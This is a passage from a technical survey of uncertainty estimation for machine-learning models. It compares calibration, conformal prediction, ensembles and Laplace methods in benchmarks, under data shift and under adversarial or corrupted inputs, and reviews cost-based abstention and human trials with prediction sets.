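Any conformal guarantee for these combinations still holds only on average over inputs, so coverage can be lower for unfamiliar cases than for familiar ones. A Laplace term may narrow this gap, but the guarantee does not ensure that it will. Kim and colleagues also warn that a network may map a severely shifted input to features that resemble those of familiar inputs. The Laplace term then stays small, and the interval can be as narrow as for an ordinary case.

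## Which methods do best in side-by-side tests?

The evidence a method uses limits which errors it can detect, but only experiments show how many it detects in practice. Results from separate papers are hard to compare because the networks, data and settings differ. The most useful studies apply many methods to the same networks and data.

### The probly benchmark

Hofman and colleagues used their probly software package to compare 23 methods against a plain network on ImageNet. They started from a downloaded ResNet-50, trained it for 20 more passes through the data and repeated each test with three random seeds. For selective prediction, they ranked images by total uncertainty and averaged the accuracy over all answer rates. For OOD detection, they ranked images by epistemic uncertainty and calculated the AUROC. The table shows about half of the methods.

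| Method | Post-hoc? | Selective prediction | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | – | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Temperature scaling | Yes | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| Vector scaling | Yes | 0.887 | 0.726 | 0.738 |
| Laplace approximation | Yes | 0.916 | 0.785 | 0.821 |
| Efficient credal prediction | Yes | 0.860 | 0.644 | 0.678 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Only if the network already has dropout | 0.921 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
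| Ten new last layers on one network | Partly | 0.902 | 0.681 | 0.733 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | No | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Credal wrapper | Only for a finished ensemble | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 |
| DDU (feature density with constrained training) | No | 0.928 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| Evidential network | No | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.743 |
| Posterior network (also evidential) | No | 0.879 | 0.547 | 0.564 |

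The plain network did better at selective prediction than every post-hoc method in the table and slightly worse than the deep ensemble. Its ordinary probabilities are therefore a sensible first choice for someone who only wants to refer doubtful cases.

In far-OOD detection, however, the Laplace approximation matched the deep ensemble, and both clearly beat the plain network. But on CIFAR-10, Laplace had the lowest far-OOD AUROC, at 0.901, compared with 0.912 for the plain network and 0.928 for the ensemble.

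The credal wrapper uses the same ten networks as the deep ensemble, so its better OOD detection comes entirely from how it summarises their outputs. It takes the lowest and highest probability that the networks give each class, and measures epistemic uncertainty as the difference between the highest and lowest entropy possible within those ranges.

Both evidential methods did poorly on both tasks. Chun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Transformation Network*, had more success by adding evidential outputs to a finished network. They trained a small module that rescales the logits differently for each input and treats the results as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. They report better uncertainty estimates than those from ensembles, dropout and Laplace on image classification and language-model questions, with almost no extra running time. They were testing their own method,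 so these results are weaker evidence than an independent comparison.

### Choosing which examples to label

Active learning means choosing which unlabelled examples people should label next. In theory, epistemic uncertainty is the right guide because more labels can reduce it. Hofman and colleagues started with a small labelled set, used each method to choose further examples in several rounds, retrained the network after each round and averaged its accuracy. They compared the methods with random choice and with margin sampling, which picks the examples where the plain network's two highest probabilities are closest.

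| How examples were chosen | Letters | Synthetic data | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, random | 0.934 | 0.875 | 0.794 |
| Plain network, margin | 0.959 | 0.890 | 0.815 |
| Dropout, total uncertainty | 0.963 | 0.822 | 0.817 |
| Dropout, epistemic uncertainty | 0.962 | 0.655 | 0.817 |
| Laplace, total uncertainty | 0.946 | 0.800 | 0.775 |
| Laplace, epistemic uncertainty | 0.946 | 0.574 | 0.753 |
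| Deep ensemble, total uncertainty | 0.959 | 0.857 | 0.843 |
| Deep ensemble, epistemic uncertainty | 0.960 | 0.783 | 0.843 |

On the synthetic data, no ensemble, Bayesian or credal method did as well as choosing examples at random, and epistemic uncertainty was usually a worse guide than total uncertainty. Hofman and colleagues suggest that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundaries between classes, where new labels are informative. On CIFAR-10 the ensembles did best, but mainly because they predict better. Even with randomly chosen examples, they matched the plain network using margin sampling.

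Label smoothing with margin sampling gave the best results on the letters and the synthetic data (0.971 and 0.893), but label smoothing changes how the model is trained. Margin sampling did worse with temperature scaling, the post-hoc alternative, than without it on all three data sets.

### When the correct answer is a distribution

When many people label the same image, the share of votes for each class estimates that class's probability. Hofman and colleagues used such data to check estimates for individual images, which is not possible with one label per image. One data set has 7,240 microscope images of mouse bone in three classes, with about 15 labels per image.

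One test applied conformal prediction with a 90% target to the average output of an ensemble. The sets contained 1.46 classes on average with the simple score of one minus the probability, and 1.82 with adaptive prediction sets. Average coverage was 90% for both, but the sets contained at least 90% of the votes for only 74% of images with the simple score and 79% with the adaptive one. The adaptive score therefore made coverage somewhat more even, but its sets were about a quarter larger.

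They also tested whether the range of probabilities from ten networks contained the labellers' vote share for every class. On the mouse images, it did so for only 3% to 5% of images, depending on the method. This test is very strict because, when all the labellers agree, at least one network must give their class a probability of about 0.995 or more. The votes are also noisy, since a share based on 15 votes can have a standard error of 13 percentage points. On a set of 310 MRI scans, one method's ranges contained every vote share for 83% of images, but they were 0.67 wide on average and so excluded little.

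### Recalibration compared with changes to training

For regression, *Distribution-Free and Calibrated Predictive Uncertainty in Probabilistic Machine Learning* (Dheur, 2025) compares post-hoc methods with regularisation, which adds a penalty for miscalibration to the training loss. The study covers 57 tabular data sets, three kinds of network that predict a distribution over numbers, and eight calibration methods. The post-hoc methods needed 15% of each data set for calibration, so Dheur gave the regularised networks those cases as extra training data to keep the comparison fair.

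Post-hoc methods gave the best calibration for all three kinds of network. For two of them, however, regularisation gave a better continuous ranked probability score, a proper score for predicted distributions of numbers. This is partly because Dheur chose the strength of the regularisation penalty so that this score could worsen by at most 10% on validation data, while post-hoc methods had no such limit. Combining the two approaches did not significantly improve calibration and made the proper scores worse.

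Dheur also proves that a version of quantile recalibration, the main post-hoc method in the study, is a form of conformal prediction. Let F(y | x) be the model's predicted probability that the answer is at most y. For each of n calibration cases, both methods compute u, the value of F(y | x) at the true answer. If the model were calibrated, 90% of these values would be at most 0.9.

Quantile recalibration replaces F with Φ(F), where

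Φ(u) = (number of calibration values that are at most u) / (n + 1)

Suppose there are 99 calibration cases and the 90th smallest value is 0.96. Then Φ(0.96) = 90/100, so the model's old 96% quantile becomes its new 90% quantile.

Conformal prediction can use F(y | x) as its score. For 90% coverage, its threshold is again the 90th smallest value, 0.96, so the prediction set includes every y with F(y | x) at most 0.96, and its upper end is the old 96% quantile, as before. The same argument works for any coverage level c, because Φ first reaches c at the k-th smallest value, where k is (n + 1)c rounded up.

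Each recalibrated quantile therefore has the conformal guarantee. The usual version of quantile recalibration divides by n instead of n + 1, so its coverage can fall short in small samples. Dheur suggests that this link explains why post-hoc methods are well calibrated. The guarantee holds only on average over inputs, but the study's calibration error is also an average over inputs.

### What the methods cost

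*When should we trust the annotation?* applied an ensemble, dropout and the Laplace approximation to the same base model for identifying molecules. Its settings show how the three methods differ in where they add computation.

| Method | Additional networks to train | Other preparation | Work per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of five | Four | None | Five full passes |
| Monte Carlo dropout | None | None | 50 full passes |
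| Last-layer Laplace | None | Curvature from 200 batches of training data | One full pass and 50 draws of the last layer's weights |

In the probly benchmark, training took about 3 hours for a single ImageNet network and 25 hours for an ensemble. Laplace matched the ensemble's far-OOD detection without the extra training, but its average accuracy in selective prediction was 1.9 percentage points lower. Dropout also avoided the extra training but needed 100 passes per image.

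*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that replace engineering simulations, notes that a developer can still change the number of dropout passes after training, and that more passes take longer but give a more stable estimate. Adding ensemble members, by contrast, requires training more networks.

Restricting Laplace-style methods to the last layer may reduce quality only slightly. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2026) compares linearising the whole network with linearising only its last layer, using the same sampling algorithm for both. The last-layer version gave equally good uncertainty estimates on regression, classification and language tasks, with much less computation and memory. Yang and colleagues had found the opposite for a fine-tuned language model, but they treated only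 the last layer's small LoRA matrices as uncertain, so the two results do not directly conflict.

Published running times can be a misleading measure of computation, because wall-clock time depends on the software and on how much runs in parallel. Parallel training shortens the wait without reducing the total computation. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) reports 11.6 minutes for an ensemble of ten small networks and 12.9 minutes for Laplace, but this doesn't establish that the ensemble needs less computation. For someone who already has a trained network, the rule in *Ribbon* (2026) is more useful. It leaves out the training of the shared base network but counts the training of every additional ensemble member.

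### Why the rankings change

The three tasks in the probly benchmark test different abilities. In selective prediction, a method must rank familiar inputs well by uncertainty. In OOD detection, it must assign high uncertainty to unfamiliar inputs, and in active learning, it must pick examples whose labels will improve the model. Selective prediction scores also depend on the network's accuracy.

The measure that turns a method's set of predictions into one number also matters. Gillis and Trappenberg treat the method and the measure separately, since most such methods work with most measures. Hofman and colleagues repeated their tests with other measures and concluded that the choice hardly affects selective prediction, but their ImageNet figures show some clear exceptions. Dropout had a lower average error than Laplace with entropy (8.0% against 8.4%) but a higher one with one minus the confidence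 (8.5% against 7.8%).

The effect on OOD detection was larger. The epistemic part of the confidence-based measure is zero whenever all runs predict the same class, even if their probabilities differ widely. For dropout on CIFAR-10, switching from entropy to this measure cut the AUROC for detecting photographs of house numbers from 0.90 to 0.63.

Tuning can also determine how methods rank. Hofman and colleagues generally used the settings from the paper that introduced each method. This treats methods alike, but the settings may suit some of them badly, and the high dropout rate of 0.5 may be an example. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) avoids relying on one dropout rate by listing dropout at 0.1 and 0.5 as separate methods.

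QUMPHY's *Report on developing methods on uncertainty quantification* (2026), from a European measurement project, compared eight uncertainty methods on medical models that use optical pulse sensor data to detect an irregular heartbeat or estimate blood pressure. The best method again depended on the task, the form of the uncertainty estimate, the evaluation measure and whether the researchers assessed reliability over the whole test set or within smaller groups.

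A fair comparison therefore has to give every method the same labelled data, including any calibration cases, and a similar amount of tuning. It should use the same measure where possible and report accuracy separately. Post-hoc methods should also start from the same trained network. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (Sørensen, Richter and colleagues, 2026) did this for most of the nine methods it tested on sleep recordings from rodents. Methods that combined separately trained networks did best, but their gains over a single network were modest on familiar data.

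Much of an ensemble's benefit comes from its members reaching different solutions, so a fair test needs members trained from separate starting points. On ImageNet, all ten members of the probly ensemble started from the same downloaded weights and differed only through the randomness of further training. The benchmark may therefore understate how well a fully independent ensemble would perform, though training one would take far more than 25 hours.

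## What happens when the data change or an attacker interferes?

After a developer calibrates a model, its inputs can change, and so can the relation between inputs and correct answers. In covariate shift, only the inputs change. A hospital may start to receive more scans from an older scanner, but the same scan would still lead to the same diagnosis. In conditional shift, the same input calls for a different answer, perhaps because doctors have revised the criteria for a disease.

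Both changes break exchangeability, but they affect an uncertainty estimate differently. In the earlier recalibration example, the classifier was right on 68% of images like A and 20% of images like B. A confidence of 0.63 was calibrated when one image in ten was like B, but if half are, accuracy falls to 44%. A developer who can tell the two kinds apart can detect and correct for this change without new labels. If doctors revise the criteria, the 68% itself changes, and the developer cannot detect that from the images.

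| Family | When the inputs change | When the relation changes |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | Each output covers a different mix of cases, so its accuracy changes | The same cases are right more or less often than before |
| Conformal prediction | Exchangeability fails, but weights can restore the guarantee | Exchangeability fails, and weights based on inputs cannot restore it |
| Laplace approximation | Variance may rise, by an amount that depends on the prior | The posterior still describes the old relation |
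| Feature distance | The distance rises if the features preserve the change | The distance stays the same |
| Repeated runs | Runs may disagree more, but need not | Runs can agree on the old answer |
| Stated confidence | The number may not track accuracy on new kinds of question | The model may be confident in an outdated fact |

Exchangeability also fails without shift when neighbouring cases depend on each other, as in many time series. Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues (2022), in *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data*, prove that split conformal prediction still comes close to its target coverage if the distribution stays the same and observations far apart in time are almost independent. Dependence of this kind is therefore a smaller problem than shift.

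### Calibration on altered images

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) published an early large comparison of uncertainty estimates under shift, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They applied 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images. Temperature scaling was well calibrated on undistorted images, but its calibration error rose sharply as the distortions grew stronger. Ensembles stayed better calibrated, and five models were enough for most of the benefit.

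Temperature scaling has the same weakness on satellite images. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) fitted linear classifiers to the features of 16 fixed image networks and added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the images. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% at the third of five cloud levels, and almost every model became overconfident. At that level, temperature scaling left the ECE of the networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images almost unchanged (0.400 before, 0.403 after). They had fitted the temperature on 400 clean images, so it did not account for the effect of cloud.

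Ensembles helped only partly, possibly because the five members were linear classifiers on the same features and could not differ as much as separately trained networks. Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, a model whose variance depends on where the training inputs lie, roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but raised it on clean images from 0.036 to 0.108.

Letting the models abstain on the least confident 10% of images also failed to solve the problem, because the gain in accuracy shrank towards zero as the corruption became more severe. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the features of networks pretrained on satellite images change too little under corruption for the classifier to lower its confidence. Their evidence is a correlation across networks, and one network showed little overconfidence even though its features were similarly stable.

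Another option is to make confidence depend directly on how unfamiliar an input's features are. Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026), in *TrustMix*, combine the model's prediction with a fallback distribution:

combined prediction = T(x) × model's prediction + (1 − T(x)) × fallback

The weight T(x) lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the Mahalanobis distance grows. A small network learns the rate of this decrease from ordinary held-out data, where some cases already lie further from the training data than others. For classifiers, the method mixes distributions over logits instead of distributions over probabilities.

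The table gives the ECE of a Vision Transformer on ImageNet pictures and on heavily corrupted versions of them.

| Method | Ordinary images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.058 | 0.028 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.034 | 0.101 |
| TrustMix | 0.018 | 0.021 |

Temperature scaling worsened this network's calibration on corrupted images, as Hekler and colleagues had found for other recent networks. TrustMix avoided this, though its log loss on those images was no better than the unchanged network's. With a different network on CIFAR-100, TrustMix's advantage over temperature scaling on corrupted images was within the margin of error.

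The fallback is an assumption about data the developer has not seen. By default, it uses the average and spread of the model's predictions on the training data, and these may be wrong for inputs far from that data. The distance also predicts errors imperfectly. Its rank correlation with the model's loss was 0.49 for estimating age from faces but only 0.08 for predicting a ship's engine power.

### Twelve methods at three degrees of shift

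*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tests prediction intervals under conditions that differ from those in training. It compares 12 methods on seven public data sets with a coverage target of 95%, and tunes every method only on data from the original conditions.

Without shift, the training and test cases came from a random split. Under soft shift, the test cases were skewed towards one end of a physical variable's range but still overlapped the training cases in most data sets. Under hard shift, five data sets required extrapolation, for instance to concrete older than any training specimen or to hotter days at a power plant. The other two involved a jet engine with a new kind of fault and an air-quality sensor that stayed in use from autumn into winter.

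The table shows average coverage over the seven data sets, and width as a share of the full range of answers. The four conformal methods add a post-hoc step to a trained model, while most of the others need a particular kind of model or training.

| Method | No shift | Soft shift | Worst group, soft shift | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
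| Bayesian neural network | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Boosted trees, normal distribution | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Quantile forest | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Boosted trees, quantiles | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Quantile network | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
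| Split conformal, constant width | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Conformalised quantile regression | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Weighted conformal (answered cases only) | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.36 |

Without shift, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of the test cases on every data set. Under hard shift, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always give an interval. Ranking these methods by average coverage is a poor way to choose one. The conformal Gaussian process had the highest average but covered only 32% of cases on the yacht data, and a test of interval quality found no systematic difference between methods. However, with only seven data sets, the test could easily have missed a difference.

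Soft shift did less damage on average, but for most methods, coverage in the worst group was 5 to 10 percentage points lower. On three data sets, the groups were ranges of the shifted variable, and coverage was lowest for the cases furthest from the training data.

The methods failed for different reasons. A tree-based model predicts from the training cases in the same branch as the new case, so its predictions and intervals stop changing beyond the training range. Lawal and colleagues trained models on buildings with a glazing ratio of at most 25% and tested them on buildings with 40%. In one run, two tree-based methods still predicted an average heating load of 22.8 kWh/m², the value for 25% glazing, when the true average was 25.4. The tree-based methods had between 2% and 4% coverage on these data. Conformal calibration could not correct this because it adjusted the intervals by an amount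 that suited the original buildings.

The Gaussian process kept more coverage because its intervals widen away from the training data. How fast they widen depends on its kernel, a function that sets how closely the outputs for two inputs are related. On data from ship engines, the intervals from one kernel covered every case but were twice as wide as the full range of answers. Those from another kernel covered 80% of cases and were 1.39 times as wide as that range.

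The deep ensemble's intervals were usually wider where its errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65, but they were too narrow. Multiplying their widths by a constant might restore coverage without changing this correlation. The study did not test whether a constant fitted to the original data would be large enough.

Tuning helped without shift and under soft shift, but not reliably under hard shift. The rank correlation between improvement on held-out original data and improvement on test data was 0.33 without shift, 0.40 under soft shift and 0.04 under hard shift. Held-out cases from the original conditions cannot show how a model behaves far from those conditions. The tuned kernels raised the coverage of the conformal Gaussian process from 25% to 72% on the building data, but cut it from 100% to 54% on the ship-engine data.

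Average coverage was 46% under extrapolation, compared with 81% under the new fault and the change of season. But the seasonal change was harder to detect from the inputs. At most 1.6% of the sensor's winter data lay outside the earlier range on any one input, yet the Gaussian process's monthly coverage from December to March was only 69% to 74%. Across all data sets and methods, the loss of coverage had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the increase in prediction error. Measuring the error on a few labelled cases from the new conditions can therefore give a useful warning.

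A badly chosen calibration set can lower coverage even without shift. The jet-engine data contain many readings per engine. When calibration readings came from engines in the training set, coverage on new engines fell by up to 6 percentage points, because the model made smaller errors on engines it had trained on. Developers should therefore keep all readings from one engine, or one patient, in the same data split.

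### Weighted conformal prediction

If only the inputs change, conformal prediction can keep its guarantee by giving more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new data. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, define the weight of an input x as

w(x) = probability of x in the new data / probability of x in the calibration data

For continuous inputs, these are probability densities.

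The proof adapts the earlier rank argument. Suppose we know all n + 1 cases but not which of them is the new one. If it is case i, the joint probability contains the new probability of xᵢ and the calibration probabilities of all the other inputs. That equals w(xᵢ) times a product that is the same for every i. The chance that case i is the new one is therefore

pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ₊₁))

instead of 1/(n + 1). The probabilities of the answers cancel only because the relation between inputs and answers has not changed.

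The threshold is the smallest calibration score at which the chances of all scores up to and including it sum to at least 1 − α. This sum excludes the new case's chance because that case's score is unknown. The correct label's score is then at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − α.

Suppose 10% of calibration images resemble B, but half of the images in use do. The weights are 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for images like A and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for images like B. With 90 calibration images like A and ten like B, the weights sum to 100. A new image like B adds 5, so its share of the total is 5/105, or 4.8%. The calibration scores hold the other 95.2%, which is enough to reach the required 90%.

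With 18 images like A and two like B, the new image's share is 5/25, or 20%. The calibration scores make up only the other 80%, which is short of the target coverage, so the method must keep every label. In regression the interval would be infinite, which amounts to abstaining.

A common measure of this loss of information is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the calibration weights divided by the sum of their squares. It is 36 for the 100 images and about 7 for the 20.

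Developers rarely know the weights, but they can estimate them without new labels. They train a classifier to tell calibration inputs from new inputs and weight each input by the estimated odds that it is new, p/(1 − p). Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on measurements of aerofoil noise with a 90% coverage target. Under an artificial shift, ordinary split conformal prediction covered 82.2% of cases. Exact weights raised coverage to 90.8% and estimated weights to 91.0%. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe similar weights for label shift, where some answers become more common but the inputs for each answer look the same as before.

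The weights are defined only if every kind of new input can also occur in the calibration data. Otherwise the ratio has a zero denominator for some inputs, and the calibration cases contain no direct evidence about the model's errors on them.

In the engineering tests, the weighted method had the highest coverage under soft shift, but often only by abstaining. It gave no finite interval for 26% of the concrete cases (effective sample size 38), 54% of the building cases (12) and 76% of the yacht cases (7). The method abstained slightly more often with exact weights than with estimated ones, so the main cause was small samples rather than errors in the weights.

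Under hard shift, the method abstained on 85% of cases on average, and on 98% where the task required extrapolation. Abstaining is sensible there, but the method's remaining answers were not always reliable. On the concrete data, it answered 3% of cases, and only 67% of those intervals contained the true strength.

The method covered 97% of the cases it answered with the new engine fault and 95% with the change of season. However, the guarantee does not apply to these data because the relation between inputs and outcomes had changed, and weights based only on inputs cannot detect such a change.

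### Updating the sets as labels arrive

If correct answers keep arriving, a method can adjust its sets without knowing how the data have changed. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed error rate α in the threshold with a level α(t), which they update after every case:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

Here err(t) is 1 if the set missed the answer and 0 if the set contained it, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045, which makes the next sets larger. A hit raises the level by 0.0005, so nine hits offset one miss.

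The guarantee requires no assumption about the data. If the level falls below 0, the set includes every answer, so it cannot miss and the level rises again. If the level goes above 1, the set is empty, so it always misses and the level falls. The level therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T cases gives

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (γT)

With a starting level of 0.1 and the settings above, the right side is 181/T. After 1,000 cases, the guarantee still allows a miss rate as high as 28%. After 10,000, the rate must lie between 8.2% and 11.8%. A larger step size tightens the limit but makes the set sizes fluctuate more.

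The guarantee covers only the average over time, but in practice the updates can also keep coverage steady over shorter periods. Gibbs and Candès predicted the daily volatility of 12 share prices and showed detailed results for four where a fixed level had clearly failed, including Fannie Mae's during the 2008 financial crisis. With updates, coverage over 500-day periods differed from 90% by no more than chance would explain.

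The method needs prompt labels. Suppose that after a shift 30% of sets miss the answer, a level of 0.05 would restore 90% coverage, and each label arrives 100 cases late. The first 100 late labels all concern sets that the method issued before any correction, so they lower the level by 0.005 × 100 × 0.2 = 0.1, from 0.1 to 0. With immediate labels, misses would have become rarer as the level fell towards 0.05, and the level would have settled near that value.

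*Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) describes this overshoot. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) proves that the guarantees of a related method still hold with delays of up to D rounds, but some terms that depend on the step size become D times as large. Labels that never arrive are a separate problem, for example when a hospital takes biopsies only from patients with suspicious scans.

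### Altered inputs

An attacker can choose the change that does the most harm, so average results under ordinary data shift are a poor guide to performance under attack. A small change to an input can raise or lower a model's confidence without changing its answer, because the answer depends only on which logit is highest.

If an alteration moves the logits from 3, 1 and 0 to 1.2, 1 and 0, the classifier still picks the first class, but its confidence falls from 0.84 to 0.47. Many such cases could overload the reviewers of doubtful answers. If the alteration instead moves the logits to 6, 1 and 0, the confidence rises to 0.99, and a wrong answer could escape review. Checking accuracy alone would detect neither change.

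Ordinary conformal sets also lose their guarantee when someone alters the inputs after calibration. According to *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025), work from 2022 first demonstrated this failure and offered the first remedy. Robust versions guarantee coverage for every alteration up to a chosen size ε. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) describes them in terms of a conservative score, which is a lower bound on the label's score across all inputs within ε of the one received.

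The correct label's score for the original input is at or below the threshold with a probability of at least 90%. When it is, the label stays in the set after the alteration, because the original input lies within ε of the altered one and the conservative score therefore cannot be higher than the original score. For example, if an alteration of size ε can change a score by at most 0.05, the method can subtract 0.05 from every score to get the conservative scores.

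The protection makes the sets larger. In the earlier split conformal example, a set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.10, so it can hold at most ten classes. Subtracting 0.05 from this cut-off lowers it to 0.05 and allows up to 20 classes. Subtracting 0.10 lowers it to zero, so on ImageNet every set would contain all 1,000 classes. For images A and B, subtracting 0.06 is enough to expand the set from two classes to all three.

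A tight limit on how much the score can change is therefore essential. Networks can be designed so that their outputs change only slowly, but someone with a finished network may not have that option. Randomised smoothing instead adds random noise to the input. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness* mentions two methods from 2024, one of which applies after training, that reduced set sizes considerably while keeping coverage under attack.

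*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) reduces the computation to a single noisy copy of each input by proving a weaker guarantee. Earlier methods ensure that if an input's ordinary set contains the answer, the set they produce after the input is altered will contain it too. This method ensures only that altered inputs have the chosen coverage on average. None of these guarantees applies to alterations larger than ε.

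### Corrupted calibration data

Wrong labels in the calibration set can also break the guarantee. *Privacy-Preserving Conformal Prediction Under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) considers random errors, where a label has a probability β of being replaced with a random one of the k classes. At a given threshold, the share of calibration labels inside the sets is then

(1 − β) × true coverage + β × (average set size / k)

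Suppose there are ten classes and each calibration label has probability β = 0.05 of being replaced by a class chosen uniformly at random. If the prediction sets contain two labels on average, a measured coverage of 90% means a true coverage of (0.90 − 0.01)/0.95, or 93.7%. These random errors make the sets larger than necessary, but a developer who knows β can correct the threshold.

Deliberate errors in the calibration scores can raise or lower coverage. With 99 calibration cases and a 90% target, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If five of the scores are falsely low, the threshold can fall to what should have been the 85th smallest, which reduces average coverage to 85%. Ten falsely high scores can raise the threshold so much that every set contains every label.

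A developer who is confident that no more than five scores are false can use the 95th smallest score instead, which makes the sets larger. That threshold is at least as high as the 90th smallest true score, so coverage is again at least 90%.

Online updates depend on every new label, so wrong labels can corrupt them for as long as the system runs. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026) confirms that the usual guarantees can fail when labels are wrong, and proposes more robust updates. For example, if someone records half of the misses as hits, an ordinary update with a 10% target holds the recorded miss rate at 10% while the true rate is 20%. An operator can detect this by having a second person check a random sample of the recorded outcomes.

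## Do uncertainty estimates improve decisions in use?

An uncertainty estimate affects an outcome only if a system or a person acts on it. In selective prediction, the system compares the estimate with a threshold to decide whether to answer. A system can also show someone the estimate, or a prediction set, and leave the decision to them, in which case the benefit depends on how they respond.

### Setting an abstention threshold from costs

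Suppose a wrong answer costs a hospital $500 on average and referring a scan to a doctor costs $50. If the classifier's calibrated confidence is p, the expected cost of letting it answer is (1 − p) × 500. This is less than the cost of referral when p is above 0.9. In general, the threshold is

1 − (cost of referral / cost of an error)

With a corrected confidence of 0.63, images A and B would both go to a doctor. If an error cost only $100, the threshold would be 0.5 and the classifier would label both itself, although it is right on only 20% of images like B.

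The cost of referral should include doctors' mistakes. If doctors misread 4% of the referred scans, a referral costs 50 + 0.04 × 500 = $70 and the threshold falls to 0.86.

Different errors can also have different costs. Suppose a missed cancer costs $10,000, a false alarm $500 and a referral $100. If q is the probability of cancer, the system should report "no cancer" when q is below 0.01 and "cancer" when it is above 0.8, and refer everything in between. *A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Multimodal Biomedical Machine Learning* recommends a simpler rule for decisions with unequal costs, which is to refer a case when the entropy of its prediction exceeds a threshold. But with two classes, entropy is the same for q = 0.1 and q = 0.9, so no single entropy threshold can refer the first case and report cancer in the second, as these costs require.

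### Bounding the error rate of answered cases

An operator may prefer a safety target, such as an error rate of at most 1% among answered cases. To check it, the developer fixes the threshold, runs the system on new labelled cases and counts the errors among those it answers. If the true error rate is e, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − e)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of e that makes this chance 5%:

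e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system answers 300 labelled cases without an error, the 95% upper bound on its error rate among answered cases is about 1%. With one error the bound rises to 1.6%, and with three it rises to 2.6%. A bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 answers without an error. A system that answers 60% of its cases needs 500 labelled cases to produce 300 answers.

The bound is valid only if the developer chose the threshold without looking at these cases. Suppose a developer tries 20 abstention rules, each with a true error rate of 1%, on separate sets of 300 answered cases. Each rule has a 5% chance of making no errors, but the chance that at least one of the 20 makes none is about 63%. Learn then test, described earlier, avoids this problem by checking thresholds in a fixed order.

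The cases must also be independent, so 300 scans from 30 patients provide less evidence than 300 scans from different patients. The bound does not apply to each group separately, either. If only 15 of the 300 answered cases come from children and the model makes no errors on them, its error rate for children could still be as high as 18%.

### Prediction sets in controlled trials

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested whether people make better choices with a conformal set. They randomly assigned 450 people to recognise objects in photographs, identify the emotion in online comments or classify names in sentences. They also randomised whether each person received no help, the model's three most probable labels or a conformal set with about the same coverage.

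People with conformal sets were more accurate than both other groups on all three tasks. On the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who always saw three labels. The conformal sets were smaller, averaging between 1.7 and 2.5 labels, and their size showed how uncertain the model was. When the researchers repeated the emotion task with sets averaging 2.8 labels instead of 2.5, accuracy fell to 56.9%. The sets did not consistently make people faster.

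However, the model alone was right 67% of the time on emotions and 91% on names, more often than people were even with its help. For these two tasks, an operator who cared only about average accuracy would have used the model alone. On the photographs, people were more accurate than the model even without help. People without help also did worse on the cases where the model was uncertain, which shows a limit of referring such cases to them. A doctor who receives the doubtful cases may therefore make more mistakes on them than on ordinary ones.

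Sets are less helpful when they are long. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) describes an experiment in which 600 people labelled ImageNet pictures, some with added blur, snow or frost, choosing from 1,000 classes. The table shows the estimated accuracy with each kind of help. The displays with one or ten labels also showed the model's confidence.

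| Images | No help | Top label | Top ten labels | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 41% | 63% | 64% | 66% |
| Hard, altered, sets averaging 30 labels | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
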